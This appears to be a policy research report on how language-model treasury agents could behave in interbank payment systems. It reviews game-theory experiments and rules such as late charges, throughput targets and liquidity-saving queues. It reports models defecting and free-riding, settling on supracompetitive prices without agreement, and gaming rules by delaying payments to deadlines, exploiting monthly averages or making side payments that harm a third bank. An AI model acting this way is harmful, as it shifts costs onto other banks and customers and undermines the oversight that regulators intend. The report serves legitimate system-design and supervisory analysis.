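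The 2023 version of the study reports that in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after the other player defected once. This strategy is called grim trigger, and among banks a single technical fault could set it off. GPT-4 also failed to take turns in a coordination game where the two players prefer different outcomes. Banks without central bank credit would need to take turns to share the cost of paying first. GPT-4 did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which would be simple to add to a treasury agent's instructions.

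These models are now old, and newer ones that reason at length before answering don't necessarily cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members.

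If all seven agents share a pool, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so each agent does best by contributing nothing. Yet if all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Posting liquidity is similar, since the bank that posts it bears the cost and other banks share the benefit.

Each round, the agents could also choose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish each other. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target. The table shows the results, where a free rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

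| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 0.60 |

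The reasoning models, in the lower five rows, contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to make choices that benefit themselves but harm the group. But o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned harder, so the difference may come as much from how companies trained these models as from reasoning itself.

Most of the models that contributed generously rarely punished anyone, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one punished more often than they rewarded. A group of generous agents does well by itself, but a bank with a more selfish agent could join them and use their liquidity with little risk of retaliation.

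### Cooperation within two weeks

Experiments show how quickly language models in use in 2026 can settle on a shared arrangement. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers set prices for 200 periods in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market. Each seller ran on an inexpensive model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit and a record of the last 20 rounds, but didn't mention coordination or how competitors might behave.

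On the same scale from 0 to 1, markets run entirely by Claude averaged 0.79 and those run by Gemini 0.72, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT's markets averaged −0.15, mostly because prices drifted so high that customers left. Claude's markets settled within 10 to 15 periods, or two to three weeks of business days.

Retaliation again seems to have played a small part. After the first 30 periods, when a competitor newly undercut Gemini or Claude, they lowered their price in the next period only about a fifth of the time. The level of cooperation depended more on their opening prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. They then lowered their prices for a while and largely stopped changing them.

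When the reasoning model o3 played a bank's cash manager, it began by holding payments back. If several such agents started cautiously and stopped adjusting after a few weeks, they might settle on late payment as quickly as Claude settled on high prices. These two results come from different models and different tasks, so only an experiment with payments could confirm this.

### One model advising many banks

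So far each agent has worked for its own bank. If many banks used one model, its provider could in principle choose instructions that suited its clients as a group. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study this possibility mathematically in *Who Is Really Playing?*. They assume that providers advise large numbers of players, who meet at random and follow the advice, and that each provider wants the best total result for its own clients.

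In one example, the players face a prisoner's dilemma in which both lose 2 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the other loses nothing. One provider advises 90 per cent of the players. Its clients nearly always face each other, so it tells them to cooperate. A rival advises the other 10 per cent and tells them to defect. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average and the small provider's lose 0.4, both less than the 4 each player would lose if everyone defected.

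The same reasoning applies to the collateral game. Paying early costs a bank 3 cents more than waiting, but saves the bank it pays 5 cents. If a provider advises a share p of the banks and payments flow between banks at random, its clients as a group get back 5p cents on average. The provider should therefore recommend early payment if

p × C > C − D, or p > 1 − D/C.

This threshold is 60 per cent in the example, the same as for the discount factor. With a 90 per cent share, the provider's clients would spend 5.5 cents each and the other banks 2.5, compared with 7 if everyone waited.

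Under this arrangement, any client could save 3 cents by switching to the rival. If enough did, the large provider's share would fall below 60 per cent and it would stop recommending early payment. Shaki and colleagues assume that clients stay with their provider, and leave switching for future work. Lee found a similar imbalance in mixed markets, where Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek.

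A provider would also have to want this outcome. A bank buys a treasury agent to reduce its own costs, and might object if the agent spent the bank's money to benefit another client. Using the same model doesn't by itself create a common goal, because each copy may still work only for its own bank. And if each provider advised banks on only one side of the transactions, a shared model wouldn't change the equilibria.

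Shaki and colleagues prove that, in repeated play, sufficiently patient providers could sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit it to. A provider sees how its clients' opponents behaved but not who advised them, so in the proof the providers take turns under review, and the one under review makes secret test moves at random times.

If a provider other than the one under review departs from the agreement, its departure will eventually coincide with a test. The combined change is then too large for the provider under review to have caused alone, and the review moves on to the next provider. If the provider under review departs too often, the others punish it. This works when there are enough simultaneous games for chance variation to average out, and a system with fifteen banks has far too few.

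### When a shared model is wrong

A provider's large share helps its clients in games where players want to match the majority. In another of Shaki and colleagues' examples, three players each choose one of two actions, and those in the majority divide a prize. A larger provider's clients always earn more on average, because their choices are more likely to form the majority.

The fee game is similar. With the same costs as before, a bank should pay early if more than 60 per cent of the others do. If one model ran 70 per cent of the banks, its choice would determine whether the rest should pay early or wait. If it ran only half of them and waited, every other bank should wait too, but if it paid early, some of the others would still have to join before early payment became worthwhile.

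A shared model helps only if other banks can predict what it will do, and some models are more predictable than others. Every Gemini seller in Lee's experiment opened at 3.00, while DeepSeek's opening prices varied widely. Even copies of one model with identical prompts disagreed in the European Central Bank's fund experiment.

Predictable agents can also make the same mistake together. In 4 of the 20 markets run only by Gemini, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and earned less than half of what they would have earned under ordinary competition. They described this as a stable cooperative outcome. When two of the four sellers ran on Claude instead, only one market in 20 ended up overpriced, and average cooperation rose to 0.92. But cooperation averaged only 0.02 in markets with one seller from each of the four companies, so adding more models doesn't reliably solve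 the problem. Using a single model doesn't either, since most of the simulated banks in the FRAIL experiments failed even though all their depositors ran on the same one.

If the central bank doesn't lend, it is costly for two banks to behave identically, even if neither makes a mistake, because the cheapest outcome is for one to pay first and the other to use that money for its own payment. To achieve this, a shared model would have to tell one bank to pay and the other to wait, and swap their roles often enough that neither wanted to leave the arrangement.

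## Which payment-system rules would remove the reason to delay?

A central bank can make early payment the cheapest choice for every bank by charging enough for late payment or by lowering the cost of liquidity. A well-designed payment queue can have nearly the same effect. Banks then don't need to trust each other or track each other's past behaviour. But an agent that minimises costs will also look for the cheapest way to comply with a rule, and current rules leave it some room to delay payments while complying.

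The table shows how several rules would change one bank's costs in the collateral game, where collateral costs 5 cents per period and delay costs 2. Bech gives the first and fourth rows, and the others follow from the same assumptions.

| Rule | Both pay early | It pays early, the other waits | It waits, the other pays early | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 5 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Charge of 4 for paying in the afternoon | 5 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
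| Collateral cost cut to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Morning queue that offsets payments | 0 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Same queue, with a late charge of 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Queue that releases a payment only against another | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

### Charging for late payment

With no extra rule, waiting saves a bank 3 cents whatever the other bank does. A charge of more than 3 cents on afternoon payments makes paying early cheaper in either case. In general, the charge has to exceed C − D. If both banks then pay early, neither pays the charge, and each spends 5 cents instead of 7.

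Where the central bank charges an overdraft fee of 5 cents, a late charge of just over half a cent makes early payment risk-dominant, because waiting is only half a cent cheaper when the other bank is equally likely to pay early or wait. Removing the equilibrium in which both banks wait takes a charge of more than 3 cents. The penalty in Heemeijer and Heijmans's student experiment was too small to remove it.

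Switzerland has for many years charged more for payments made later in the day. Bech describes a tariff that rose in steps at 8 a.m., 11 a.m. and 2 p.m., and more steeply for larger payments. In May 2017 a simpler tariff replaced it, with surcharges from 1 p.m. and again from 4 p.m., according to the Swiss National Bank's *Disclosure report on the Swiss Interbank Clearing (SIC) payment system* (2018). The central bank expects the surcharges to encourage banks to submit payments early and provide enough liquidity.

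The tariff's effect is hard to isolate. Congestion in the Swiss system fell during the 1990s, but Bech cites research that attributes much of the improvement to looser monetary policy, which led banks to hold larger balances.

The charges were also small, never exceeding 3.50 francs per payment under the older tariff. On the 2007 Fedwire estimates given earlier, delaying a $1 million payment for four hours saved a bank between 25 and 66 cents, so a charge of a few francs would have deterred the delay. But delaying $100 million would have saved between $25 and $66. A learning agent facing such a tariff would probably learn to pay small amounts early and delay the largest ones, which matter most to other banks. Felber and Reinke (2021) report in *The Swiss Interbank Clearing (SIC) payment system* that payments between financial institutions made up only 2.5 per cent of Swiss transactions in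 2020 but about 90 per cent of their value. A charge proportional to a payment's value would avoid this problem.

In Switzerland, the sending and receiving banks are both charged for a transaction. Any part of a late charge that falls on the receiver gives the sender no reason to send the payment sooner.

An agent would also learn when the charge begins, and could delay payments until just before then. In Bech's three-period game, both banks wait until the evening and spend 9 cents each. If the system adds a charge of 4 cents for evening payments only, both banks pay in the afternoon instead, at a cost of 7 cents each. Paying in the morning would still have been cheaper for both. To move payments to the morning, the charge has to rise by more than 3 cents from each period to the next, for example to 4 cents in the afternoon and 8 cents in the evening.

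A surcharge that starts at one o'clock gives agents a reason to wait until 12:59 to pay. A charge that rose a little every minute would remove that reason, provided each increase was larger than the saving from waiting another minute.

Late charges have two other drawbacks. First, a payment system usually can't tell whether a bank held a payment back or received the order late. If a customer orders a payment at two o'clock, the charge makes that payment more expensive without making it any earlier. Second, where the central bank doesn't lend during the day, the banks' total cost is lowest when only one of them pays early. A charge above 3 cents would make both pay early and raise that total from 7 cents to 10.

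### Requiring a share of payments by noon

A throughput rule requires a bank to send a given share of its payments by a certain time. Buckle and Campbell (2003), in *Settlement bank behaviour and throughput rules in an RTGS payment system*, built a model to show why such a rule might help. Two banks owe each other the same amount, say 10, and can pay in two rounds. Each posts collateral at the start of the day and can't change the amount later, so a unit of collateral costs the same however long the bank uses it. A bank's profit is

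customer fees − cost of collateral − cost of cancelled payments − ξ × (payments sent in round one − payments received in round one).

Here ξ is the cost to a bank of each unit by which its payments to the other bank exceed those it has received. Buckle and Campbell included it because some British banks limited how much they would send another bank before receiving anything back. A bank might do this to avoid subsidising a competitor, or in case the other bank's systems failed before that bank had paid.

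If ξ is even slightly above zero, each bank does best by sending nothing in round one. Each bank then needs 10 of collateral to pay everything in round two. If each instead posted 5 and sent it in round one, it could pay the rest with the 5 it received, so the same payments would need half the collateral. A treasury agent told never to become a net provider of liquidity would in effect have a positive ξ, so it would wait.

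Requiring banks to send half their payments in round one produces the cheaper outcome, as long as the penalty for each missing unit is greater than ξ. In the model, banks send exactly the required share. Adding more targets further reduces the collateral each bank needs, to only 2.5 with three targets and four rounds.

The number of useful targets is limited, though. A single payment may be larger than a bank's target for the round, and on a quiet day the bank may not have enough orders to meet the last target.

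The saving is smaller if collateral costs more the longer a bank uses it, as in Bech's game. If both banks send half of their dollar in the morning, each spends 2.5 cents on collateral in the morning and again in the afternoon, plus 1 cent on delay. The total of 6 cents is halfway between the 5 cents of paying early and the 7 cents of waiting. Like a late charge, the penalty for missing the target also has to exceed 3 cents per dollar.

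Buckle and Campbell consider whether banks might achieve the same result without a rule, since they deal with one another every day. They accept that repeated dealings encourage some cooperation but give three reasons why it may not be enough. With many banks and unpredictable payments, free riders are hard to identify. A bank with cheap collateral has little to fear from retaliation by banks with expensive collateral. And established banks may not want an efficient system, because lower liquidity needs would make it easier for competitors to enter the business.

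Software might make free riders easier to identify. It would not help with the other two problems, and an agent that served its bank's commercial interests well might make the last one worse.

### The British targets

At the time of Buckle and Campbell's study, CHAPS banks had to send 50 per cent of their payments by noon and 75 per cent by 2:30 p.m., measured by value and averaged over a month. The Bank of England's *CHAPS Reference Manual* now sets targets of 50 per cent by noon, 75 per cent by 3 p.m. and 90 per cent by 5 p.m., still as monthly averages. The Bank presumes a breach if banks in one category miss a target by more than 2 percentage points, or if those in another miss by more than 6. Two other categories have no numerical targets, but every member must settle payments as soon as reasonably practicable.

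Buckle and Campbell treat such targets as a minimum. In their model, two targets and three rounds would let banks make payments worth three times their liquidity. CHAPS banks were already making payments worth about ten times the intraday liquidity they obtained from the Bank of England, far more than the rule required. An agent that minimised costs would have less reason to exceed the minimum.

Averaging over a month gives a bank more room to delay. Suppose a month has 21 business days with the same value of payments on each. A bank could send 50.4 per cent by noon on twenty days and nothing before noon on the remaining day, and still average 48 per cent, within the 2-point tolerance. An agent trained to meet the target at the lowest cost might save this allowance for the day when liquidity was scarcest, holding back money when other banks needed it most. A daily target would prevent this,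 but it would also penalise a bank that sensibly stopped sending payments to another bank with a technical fault.

Because the targets are based on value, a bank can meet them with a few large payments while thousands of customers wait for small ones. A flat late charge has the opposite effect, because it weighs most heavily on small payments. A central bank that used both would leave an agent fewer payments it could delay with little penalty. Bech mentions another approach from Japan, where banks were encouraged to repay certain overnight loans within the first hour of the day. A rule like that applies to particular payments, so a bank can't meet it by sending others instead.

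The British rules prevent banks from meeting their targets with payments to their own accounts or with most payments to sister companies. But the targets cover a bank's total payments to all other banks, and Buckle and Campbell point out that a bank can therefore meet them while delaying payments to a particular bank. Suppose A, B and C each owe 10 to each of the other two. A and B can meet the noon target by paying each other and leaving C until the afternoon. C must still send 10 by noon to meet its own target, and has to find all of the money itself.

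Buckle and Campbell describe this as collusion, and they had no evidence that CHAPS banks did it. Learning agents might arrive at the same pattern without any agreement, by first paying the banks that tend to return the money soonest. Separate targets for each pair of banks would prevent this, but a small bank may make too few payments to some partners to meet them reliably.

Agents might also send most of the required payments just before noon. Paying at the same time would make it easier for each bank to fund its payments with money from the others, but a fault at 11:55 would hold up half the day's payments. The Bank of England allows even the largest CHAPS banks up to an hour to switch to a standby site, so a bank that had waited until just before noon could easily miss the deadline.

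From September 2027, CHAPS is due to open at 1:30 a.m. instead of 6 a.m., according to the Bank of England's *Extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026). Banks can choose whether to send payments in the extra hours, and those that said they would accounted for about 84 per cent of CHAPS value in 2024. The throughput targets will stay the same, and the Bank of England doesn't expect to assess throughput before 6 a.m. An agent designed only to meet the targets would therefore have no reason to pay during the night. Banks also won't be able to change their intraday liquidity before 8 a.m., so an agent paying at 3 a.m. would be limited to an amount chosen earlier.

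### Settling queued payments together

A liquidity-saving mechanism reduces the cost of paying early by letting payments cancel out. In the Swiss system, which Felber and Reinke describe, each new payment goes into a queue. If the sender has enough money, the payment settles within seconds. If not, it waits in order of priority and then time of arrival. To resolve gridlock, the system checks whether the receiving bank has a payment to the sender at the front of its own queue. If it does, and the balances cover any difference, the two payments settle simultaneously. Banks must also split payments above 100 million francs where possible, so that one large payment is less likely to block a queue.

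Searching for pairs of offsetting payments can't resolve every gridlock. In the ring of A, B and C described at the start, each bank owes only the next one, so the system has to find the whole ring.

Martin and McAndrews (2006), in *Liquidity saving mechanisms*, call such a ring a cycle if all its payments are queued. If C keeps its payment out of the queue, the other two payments form a path and can't settle on their own. Once C pays A, the queue releases A's payment to B and then B's to C, so C gets its money back. But if C waits to be paid first, none of the three payments settles.

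The chance that the queue releases a payment is

chance it is in a cycle + chance it is in a path × chance that money arrives from outside the queue.

Suppose banks put 60 per cent of payments in the queue, send 20 per cent immediately and hold back 20 per cent. Half the payments outside the queue go out early, so a queued payment with no match in the queue still has a 50 per cent chance of release. If the banks owe each other in pairs, 60 per cent of queued payments find their match there, and the overall probability of release is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent. If all payments form one very large ring, a single payment missing from the queue breaks the cycle, and the probability falls to 50 per cent. A queue therefore works much less well if agents keep some payments out of it, particularly when payments form long chains.

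### When a queue still leaves a reason to wait

In Bech's version of the collateral game, an offsetting queue runs in the morning. If both banks submit their payments, the payments cancel out and neither bank needs collateral. If only one bank submits, the system settles its payment at the end of the morning, and that bank has to borrow for both periods at a cost of 10.

The queue turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Each bank now does better by doing what the other does. Paying early costs it 0 instead of 2 if the other bank pays early, and waiting costs it 7 instead of 10 if the other waits. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they pay early, and Bech expects them to choose it.

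A cautious agent might not. Let q again be the chance that the other bank waits. Paying early then costs 2qC on average, while waiting costs D + qC. Paying early is cheaper if

2qC < D + qC, or q < D/C.

With the example's costs, the limit is 40 per cent, the same as in the fee game. With q at one half, early payment is risk-dominant only if C is below 2D, which is 4 here. C is 5, so an agent that had no idea what the other would do should still wait. Bech does not make this calculation, but it follows from the costs in the table.

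A small change elsewhere would be enough to favour early payment. If collateral cost 3 instead of 5, an agent should pay early unless it thought the other bank was more than 67 per cent likely to wait. If collateral still cost 5, a late charge of 1 would also raise the threshold, to 60 per cent. Without the queue, the charge would have to exceed 3 to affect a cost-minimising bank.

Changing the queue itself could remove more of the reason to delay. In Bech's version, submitting early is risky because the system settles a lone payment at the end of the morning. If the system instead kept that payment in the queue until another arrived to offset it, a bank that submitted alone would spend 7, the same as if it had waited. The other bank's cost would rise from 2 to 7, because it could no longer use the first bank's money without giving up its own. Submitting early would never cost more than waiting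 and would sometimes cost less, so an agent wouldn't need to predict what the other bank would do.

Martin and McAndrews reach the same conclusion in a model with many banks, as long as none of them faces an unexpected demand for money. Every payment then settles in the morning, and no bank has to borrow.

Unexpected demands make it harder to design a good queue. Suppose a bank has to pay 2 to a foreign-exchange settlement system in the morning and gets 2 back only in the afternoon. It also owes another bank 8 and may receive 8 from somebody else. If it puts the payment of 8 in the queue, any incoming 8 goes straight out again, and the bank has to borrow 2. If it keeps that payment out, it can use the incoming money to cover the 2. A bank with no urgent reason to pay will therefore avoid the queue on the days when it is short of money, and an optimising agent would learn to do the same.

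Martin and McAndrews compare two queue designs. In a balance-reactive queue, a bank sets a minimum balance and the system releases its payments when its balance is above that minimum. A receipt-reactive queue releases payments only as new money comes in, regardless of how much the bank already has.

The researchers judge each design by the combined cost of delay and borrowing. The receipt-reactive queue always does at least as well as an RTGS system without a queue. It also makes each bank's best choice independent of what the others do, which leaves only one equilibrium. That would help considerably with language-model agents, because they have often failed to predict one another's choices.

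The balance-reactive queue does better than the other design when unexpected demands are small, but it can do worse than having no queue. A bank that would otherwise have paid immediately may queue its payment and wait for money to arrive. This is safer for that bank, but others that were counting on its money now have to wait too. A central bank that added such a queue for AI agents could therefore slow payments down.

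Banks may save little liquidity even when a queue is useful. In *Liquidity Saving Mechanisms and Bank Behavior in Payment Systems*, Galbiati and Soramäki simulated banks that chose how much liquidity to post and which payments to queue rather than send immediately. The queue made the system more efficient when liquidity was expensive, but banks ignored it when liquidity was cheap. At intermediate costs there were several equilibria, including some wasteful ones in which banks used the queue heavily and still posted a lot of liquidity for their other payments. This may be because money can't circulate among the immediate payments if most of the payments that would return it are in the queue.

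The replays of CHAPS and Danish payments described earlier can't show which of these equilibria banks would reach, because they held banks' behaviour fixed.

Banks also need a plan for days when the queue isn't available. CHAPS's backup infrastructure doesn't include the liquidity-saving mechanism, and the Bank of England requires banks to be able to schedule their own payments when the backup is in use. An agent trained only with the queue would first have to choose between paying now and waiting for incoming payments on a day when the main system had already failed.

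### Making liquidity cheaper

In the collateral game, paying early becomes the dominant strategy once collateral costs less than delay, which in the example means cutting C from 5 to below 2. Central banks can lower C by accepting more kinds of collateral or by making collateral easier to move. In two examples Bech gives from the 2000s, the European Central Bank began to accept commercial loans, and banks in Denmark, Norway and Sweden became able to use the same pool of collateral in all three countries' systems. Banks gain more than they save directly on collateral, because each also receives its money earlier. But a central bank that accepts riskier collateral may not recover its whole loan if a bank fails.

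Free credit without collateral would also remove the reason to delay, but it exposes the central bank to losses, and banks can exploit free credit given to others. Until 2006, the Federal Reserve gave free intraday credit to government-sponsored enterprises, such as the large mortgage-finance companies, for interest and principal payments on their securities. The enterprises paid investors early in the morning, but some had lent their cash overnight to banks, which had little reason to return it quickly. The enterprises' overdrafts sometimes lasted until shortly before Fedwire closed, leaving the Federal Reserve exposed to their possible failure all day. The Federal Reserve now requires them to fund these payments in advance.

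Treasury agents could discover this kind of opportunity on their own. If some banks had free credit and others had to pay for it, an agent that minimised costs would learn to pay the banks with free credit last.

A central bank could also charge a fee instead of taking collateral. In Bech's model, fees usually cost banks less in total than collateral does, because banks that pay at the same time owe no fee. If both banks wait, and C and F are both 5, each bank's cost is 2 cents under a fee and 7 under collateral. Collateral can be the better choice only if it costs less than half as much as the overdraft fee. But this comparison leaves out the risk that a bank defaults, which is the main reason for taking collateral.

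Another option is to supply so much money overnight that banks hardly need credit during the day. New Zealand did this in 2006, when government bonds for use as collateral were becoming scarce. Its central bank closed its automatic intraday lending facility and gave banks much larger balances. When a bank pays from its own balance, the central bank takes no intraday credit risk. Holding these balances costs a bank very little if the central bank pays interest close to the market rate. The drawback is that a change in monetary policy can then alter when banks pay.

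Cheap liquidity removes the reason to wait, but a bank still has no reason to hurry a payment if delaying it costs nothing, as the Swiss banks with large balances may illustrate. A late charge or a throughput target is likely to speed up such payments more than making liquidity even cheaper. In the collateral game with D at zero, the charge would have to exceed the full 5-cent cost of collateral, instead of 3 cents.

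Banks also hold money back in case an urgent payment comes up, and credit on demand could reduce the need for that. Felber and Reinke describe an intraday facility through which Swiss banks could borrow against collateral, without interest, between 7:30 a.m. and 4:45 p.m. A new facility is due to replace it at the end of 2027, according to the Swiss National Bank's *Information on the introduction of the Payment System Support Facility* (2026). Under the new facility, banks will be able to draw secured loans on their own initiative, directly through the payment system, whenever that system is open, including at weekends and off-peak times.

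An agent that can borrow within seconds has less reason to keep 10 in reserve for an unlikely urgent payment, but also less reason to obtain liquidity at the opening. In simulations by Markose and colleagues, banks that borrowed just in time delayed far more payments than banks that had posted money in advance. Easier borrowing could therefore reduce hoarding and still lead to later payments, unless a late charge or a target gave agents a reason to borrow early.

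## What could be required of the agents themselves?

A bank, its software supplier or a supervisor could also change the treasury agents without changing the payment system. An agent will pay early in the collateral game if its objective gives enough weight to the other bank's costs, but a bank that adopts such an objective alone loses money. Binding agreements between agents have worked well in experiments, though only in very simple games. The safeguards that central banks and international bodies have proposed are better suited to catching one faulty agent than to catching problems that a group of agents causes when each works as intended.

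### Giving weight to the other bank's costs

Suppose bank A's agent minimises

A's cost + w × B's cost,

where w is the weight it gives to the other bank. In the collateral game, with C at 5 cents and D at 2, B's choice doesn't affect the comparison. If B pays early, A's agent compares 5 + 5w for paying early with 2 + 10w for waiting. If B waits, it compares 10 + 2w with 7 + 7w. Either way, waiting saves A 3 cents and costs B 5, so the agent pays early when

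w × C > C − D, or w > 1 − D/C.

The weight must therefore exceed 0.6. Such an agent doesn't need to trust B or predict what it will do.

Under an overdraft fee, the same objective helps less. If B waits, it bears only its own delay cost, so A can't save B anything by paying early. No weight would make A's agent pay a bank early that it was sure would wait. But if B pays early and A doesn't, B owes the fee, and the agent now counts part of that. It should pay early if the chance q that B waits satisfies

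q < (D + wF) / (F + wF).

When F is 5, the limit is 40 per cent for a selfish agent and 70 per cent for one that counts both banks' costs equally. Giving the other bank's costs a weight just above 0.2 raises the limit past 50 per cent, which makes early payment risk-dominant.

A's agent can't observe what liquidity costs B. Its designer could get around this in the collateral game by adding an imaginary charge of slightly more than 3 cents for every dollar paid late. This would work like a central bank's late charge, except that no money would change hands. The designer would also need to suspend the charge when another bank had an outage.

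It is less obvious why a bank would want to adopt the new objective. If A adopts it and B doesn't, A's cost rises from 7 cents to 10 while B's falls from 7 to 2. If B has already adopted it, A still saves 3 cents by keeping a selfish agent. Choosing an objective is therefore the same prisoner's dilemma as choosing when to pay.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens to a cooperative agent among selfish ones. The researchers had six language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against one another, and told each to maximise its own points. Two players who both defected got 1 point each, and two who both cooperated got 2 each. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and averaged 0.72 points, while the other five models nearly always defected and averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. When the researchers simulated users moving to whichever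 models earned more, GPT-4o died out.

A central bank could require every member's agent to have the same objective. It would then have to inspect each agent, and a bank could still undermine the rule by telling its agent to stay out of overdraft. A real late charge of the same size would be easier to enforce, because the central bank can see when a payment arrives but not what an agent is minimising.

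Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised a related idea for trading agents in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum. According to extracts published by the law firm Burges Salmon, the Bank can use simulations to explore whether agents' objectives "could incorporate public policy objectives". In the collateral game, that would mean a w above 0.6.

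### Agreements that bind both agents

An agreement can make early payment the cheaper choice even if each agent stays selfish. Suppose A and B agree that whoever pays late owes the other 4 cents. If both pay early, each spends 5 cents. If only one pays early, it spends 10 and receives 4, while the late payer spends 2 and owes 4, so each has a net cost of 6. If both wait, the penalties cancel out and each spends 7. Paying early is now cheaper whatever the other bank does, as it would be with any penalty above 3 cents.

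The banks could also appoint a mediator, a service that decides when to send the payments of any bank that delegates to it. It announces in advance that it will send both payments in the morning if both banks delegate, and that if only one does, it will hold that bank's payment until the afternoon. If the other bank delegates, a bank spends 5 by delegating too and at least 7 by staying out. Delegating never costs more than staying out, so a cautious agent has no reason to refuse.

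Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators, along with two arrangements that rely on past behaviour, repetition and reputation. In the repeated version, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In the reputation versions, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. Agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which proposal to use.

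The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other. The first two columns of results use a scale from 0 (everyone defected) to 100 (everyone cooperated). The last column gives average points in a stag hunt, where full cooperation earns 5.

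| Arrangement | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23 | 36 | 4.9 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | 41 | 5.0 |
| Repetition | 59 | 77 | 4.8 |
| Mediation | 70 | 83 | 4.7 |
| Contracts | 80 | 84 | 4.3 |

Contracts did best of the five arrangements in the dilemmas and worst in the stag hunt, where GPT-4o and Qwen handled them badly. Reputation did the opposite. If the same holds for payments, publishing each bank's record of paying on time would help most where the central bank charges a fee, and penalties between banks would help most where it takes collateral. But the other four arrangements differed little in the stag hunt, and the researchers ran each match-up only three times.

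When the simulated users again moved to the models that earned more, the average across the four dilemmas rose to about 99 or 100 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 without any arrangement. This partly explains why a bank would accept a cooperative agent. Once a suitable agreement is in force, agents that cooperate do best for their own banks.

A bank could still lose by letting its agent negotiate. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Its results varied widely between repeats, though. A central bank or an association of banks could avoid this by writing one standard contract for everyone. The models readily accepted good proposals, and one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group.

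Players in the games also had complete information about what the others had done. Banks can't tell whether a payment is late because the order arrived late or because the sending bank deliberately delayed it, so a contract between them would penalise some banks that had done nothing wrong. The binding promises in the FRAIL experiments had a similar advantage, since the program could always identify who had broken one.

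### Agents that pay one another

Banks might not need a formal agreement if their agents could pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses such payments mathematically. Each user first decides what its agent will pay the others, depending on how all the agents act. The agents then play the game many times. The paper assumes only that each agent learns to do at least as well, on average, as it would have done by always taking the single best action.

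Such agents learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma if they cannot pay each other. If they can, one player gains by paying the other to cooperate while still defecting itself. In the collateral game, A could offer B slightly more than 3 cents to pay early, then wait for B's money. B would spend 10 cents and receive the offer, so its net cost would be just under the 7 cents it would bear by waiting too. A would spend about 5 cents in total, 2 on delay and the rest on the offer.

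Together the banks would spend 12 cents, compared with 14 if both waited and 10 if both paid early. Half of the waste would remain, and A would have no reason to remove it, because paying early too would raise its own cost to 8 cents. Each bank would also rather be the one that pays the bribe, since that bank gets nearly all the benefit.

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two players, an equilibrium with payments between them never leaves either one worse off than they would be without payments. The proof doesn't extend to three or more players, because two agents may make a deal that harms a third. In a payment system, A's agent might pay B's agent to send A its money first, so C would wait longer.

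Side payments can also defeat a rule that depends on agents competing. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The bidder who values the item most can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero, and the seller then earns almost nothing. In a worked example of a first-price auction with two bidders, side payments cut the seller's revenue by more than half. One recently proposed payment system would use an auction to identify which banks need liquidity most, but the bids would reveal little if agents had paid each other to bid low.

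A late charge is harder to undermine in this way. In the collateral game, the banks' combined cost is already lowest when both pay early, so neither can offer the other enough to make delay worthwhile.

These results apply to agents that have had a very long time to learn while payment offers stay fixed. The behaviour is still plausible, since trading bots on blockchains already pay to have their transactions processed first. Kolumbus and colleagues point out that competition law restricts payments between rival firms, but that it is unclear who would be accountable if the firms' agents started making such payments on their own. A bank could prevent such payments by letting its agent send money only on a customer's order.

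### What supervisors have proposed

Aldasoro and Desai want a person to remain involved in important decisions. They worry that similar agents could act in step, that banks could come to depend on a few suppliers, and that staff could lose the skills to take over. Their shorter policy brief recommends introducing agents in stages, starting with low-risk work such as managing queues of non-urgent payments. It also calls for audit logs and fallback procedures, in addition to the simulations with several agents mentioned earlier.

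Starting with non-urgent payments makes sense if the main danger is a costly mistake. But these are the payments an agent can most easily delay, so hoarding would probably appear there first.

Human approval has a similar weakness. A cash manager who approves an agent's advice to hold two small payments, as o3 recommended, cannot know that fourteen other cash managers have just approved the same advice.

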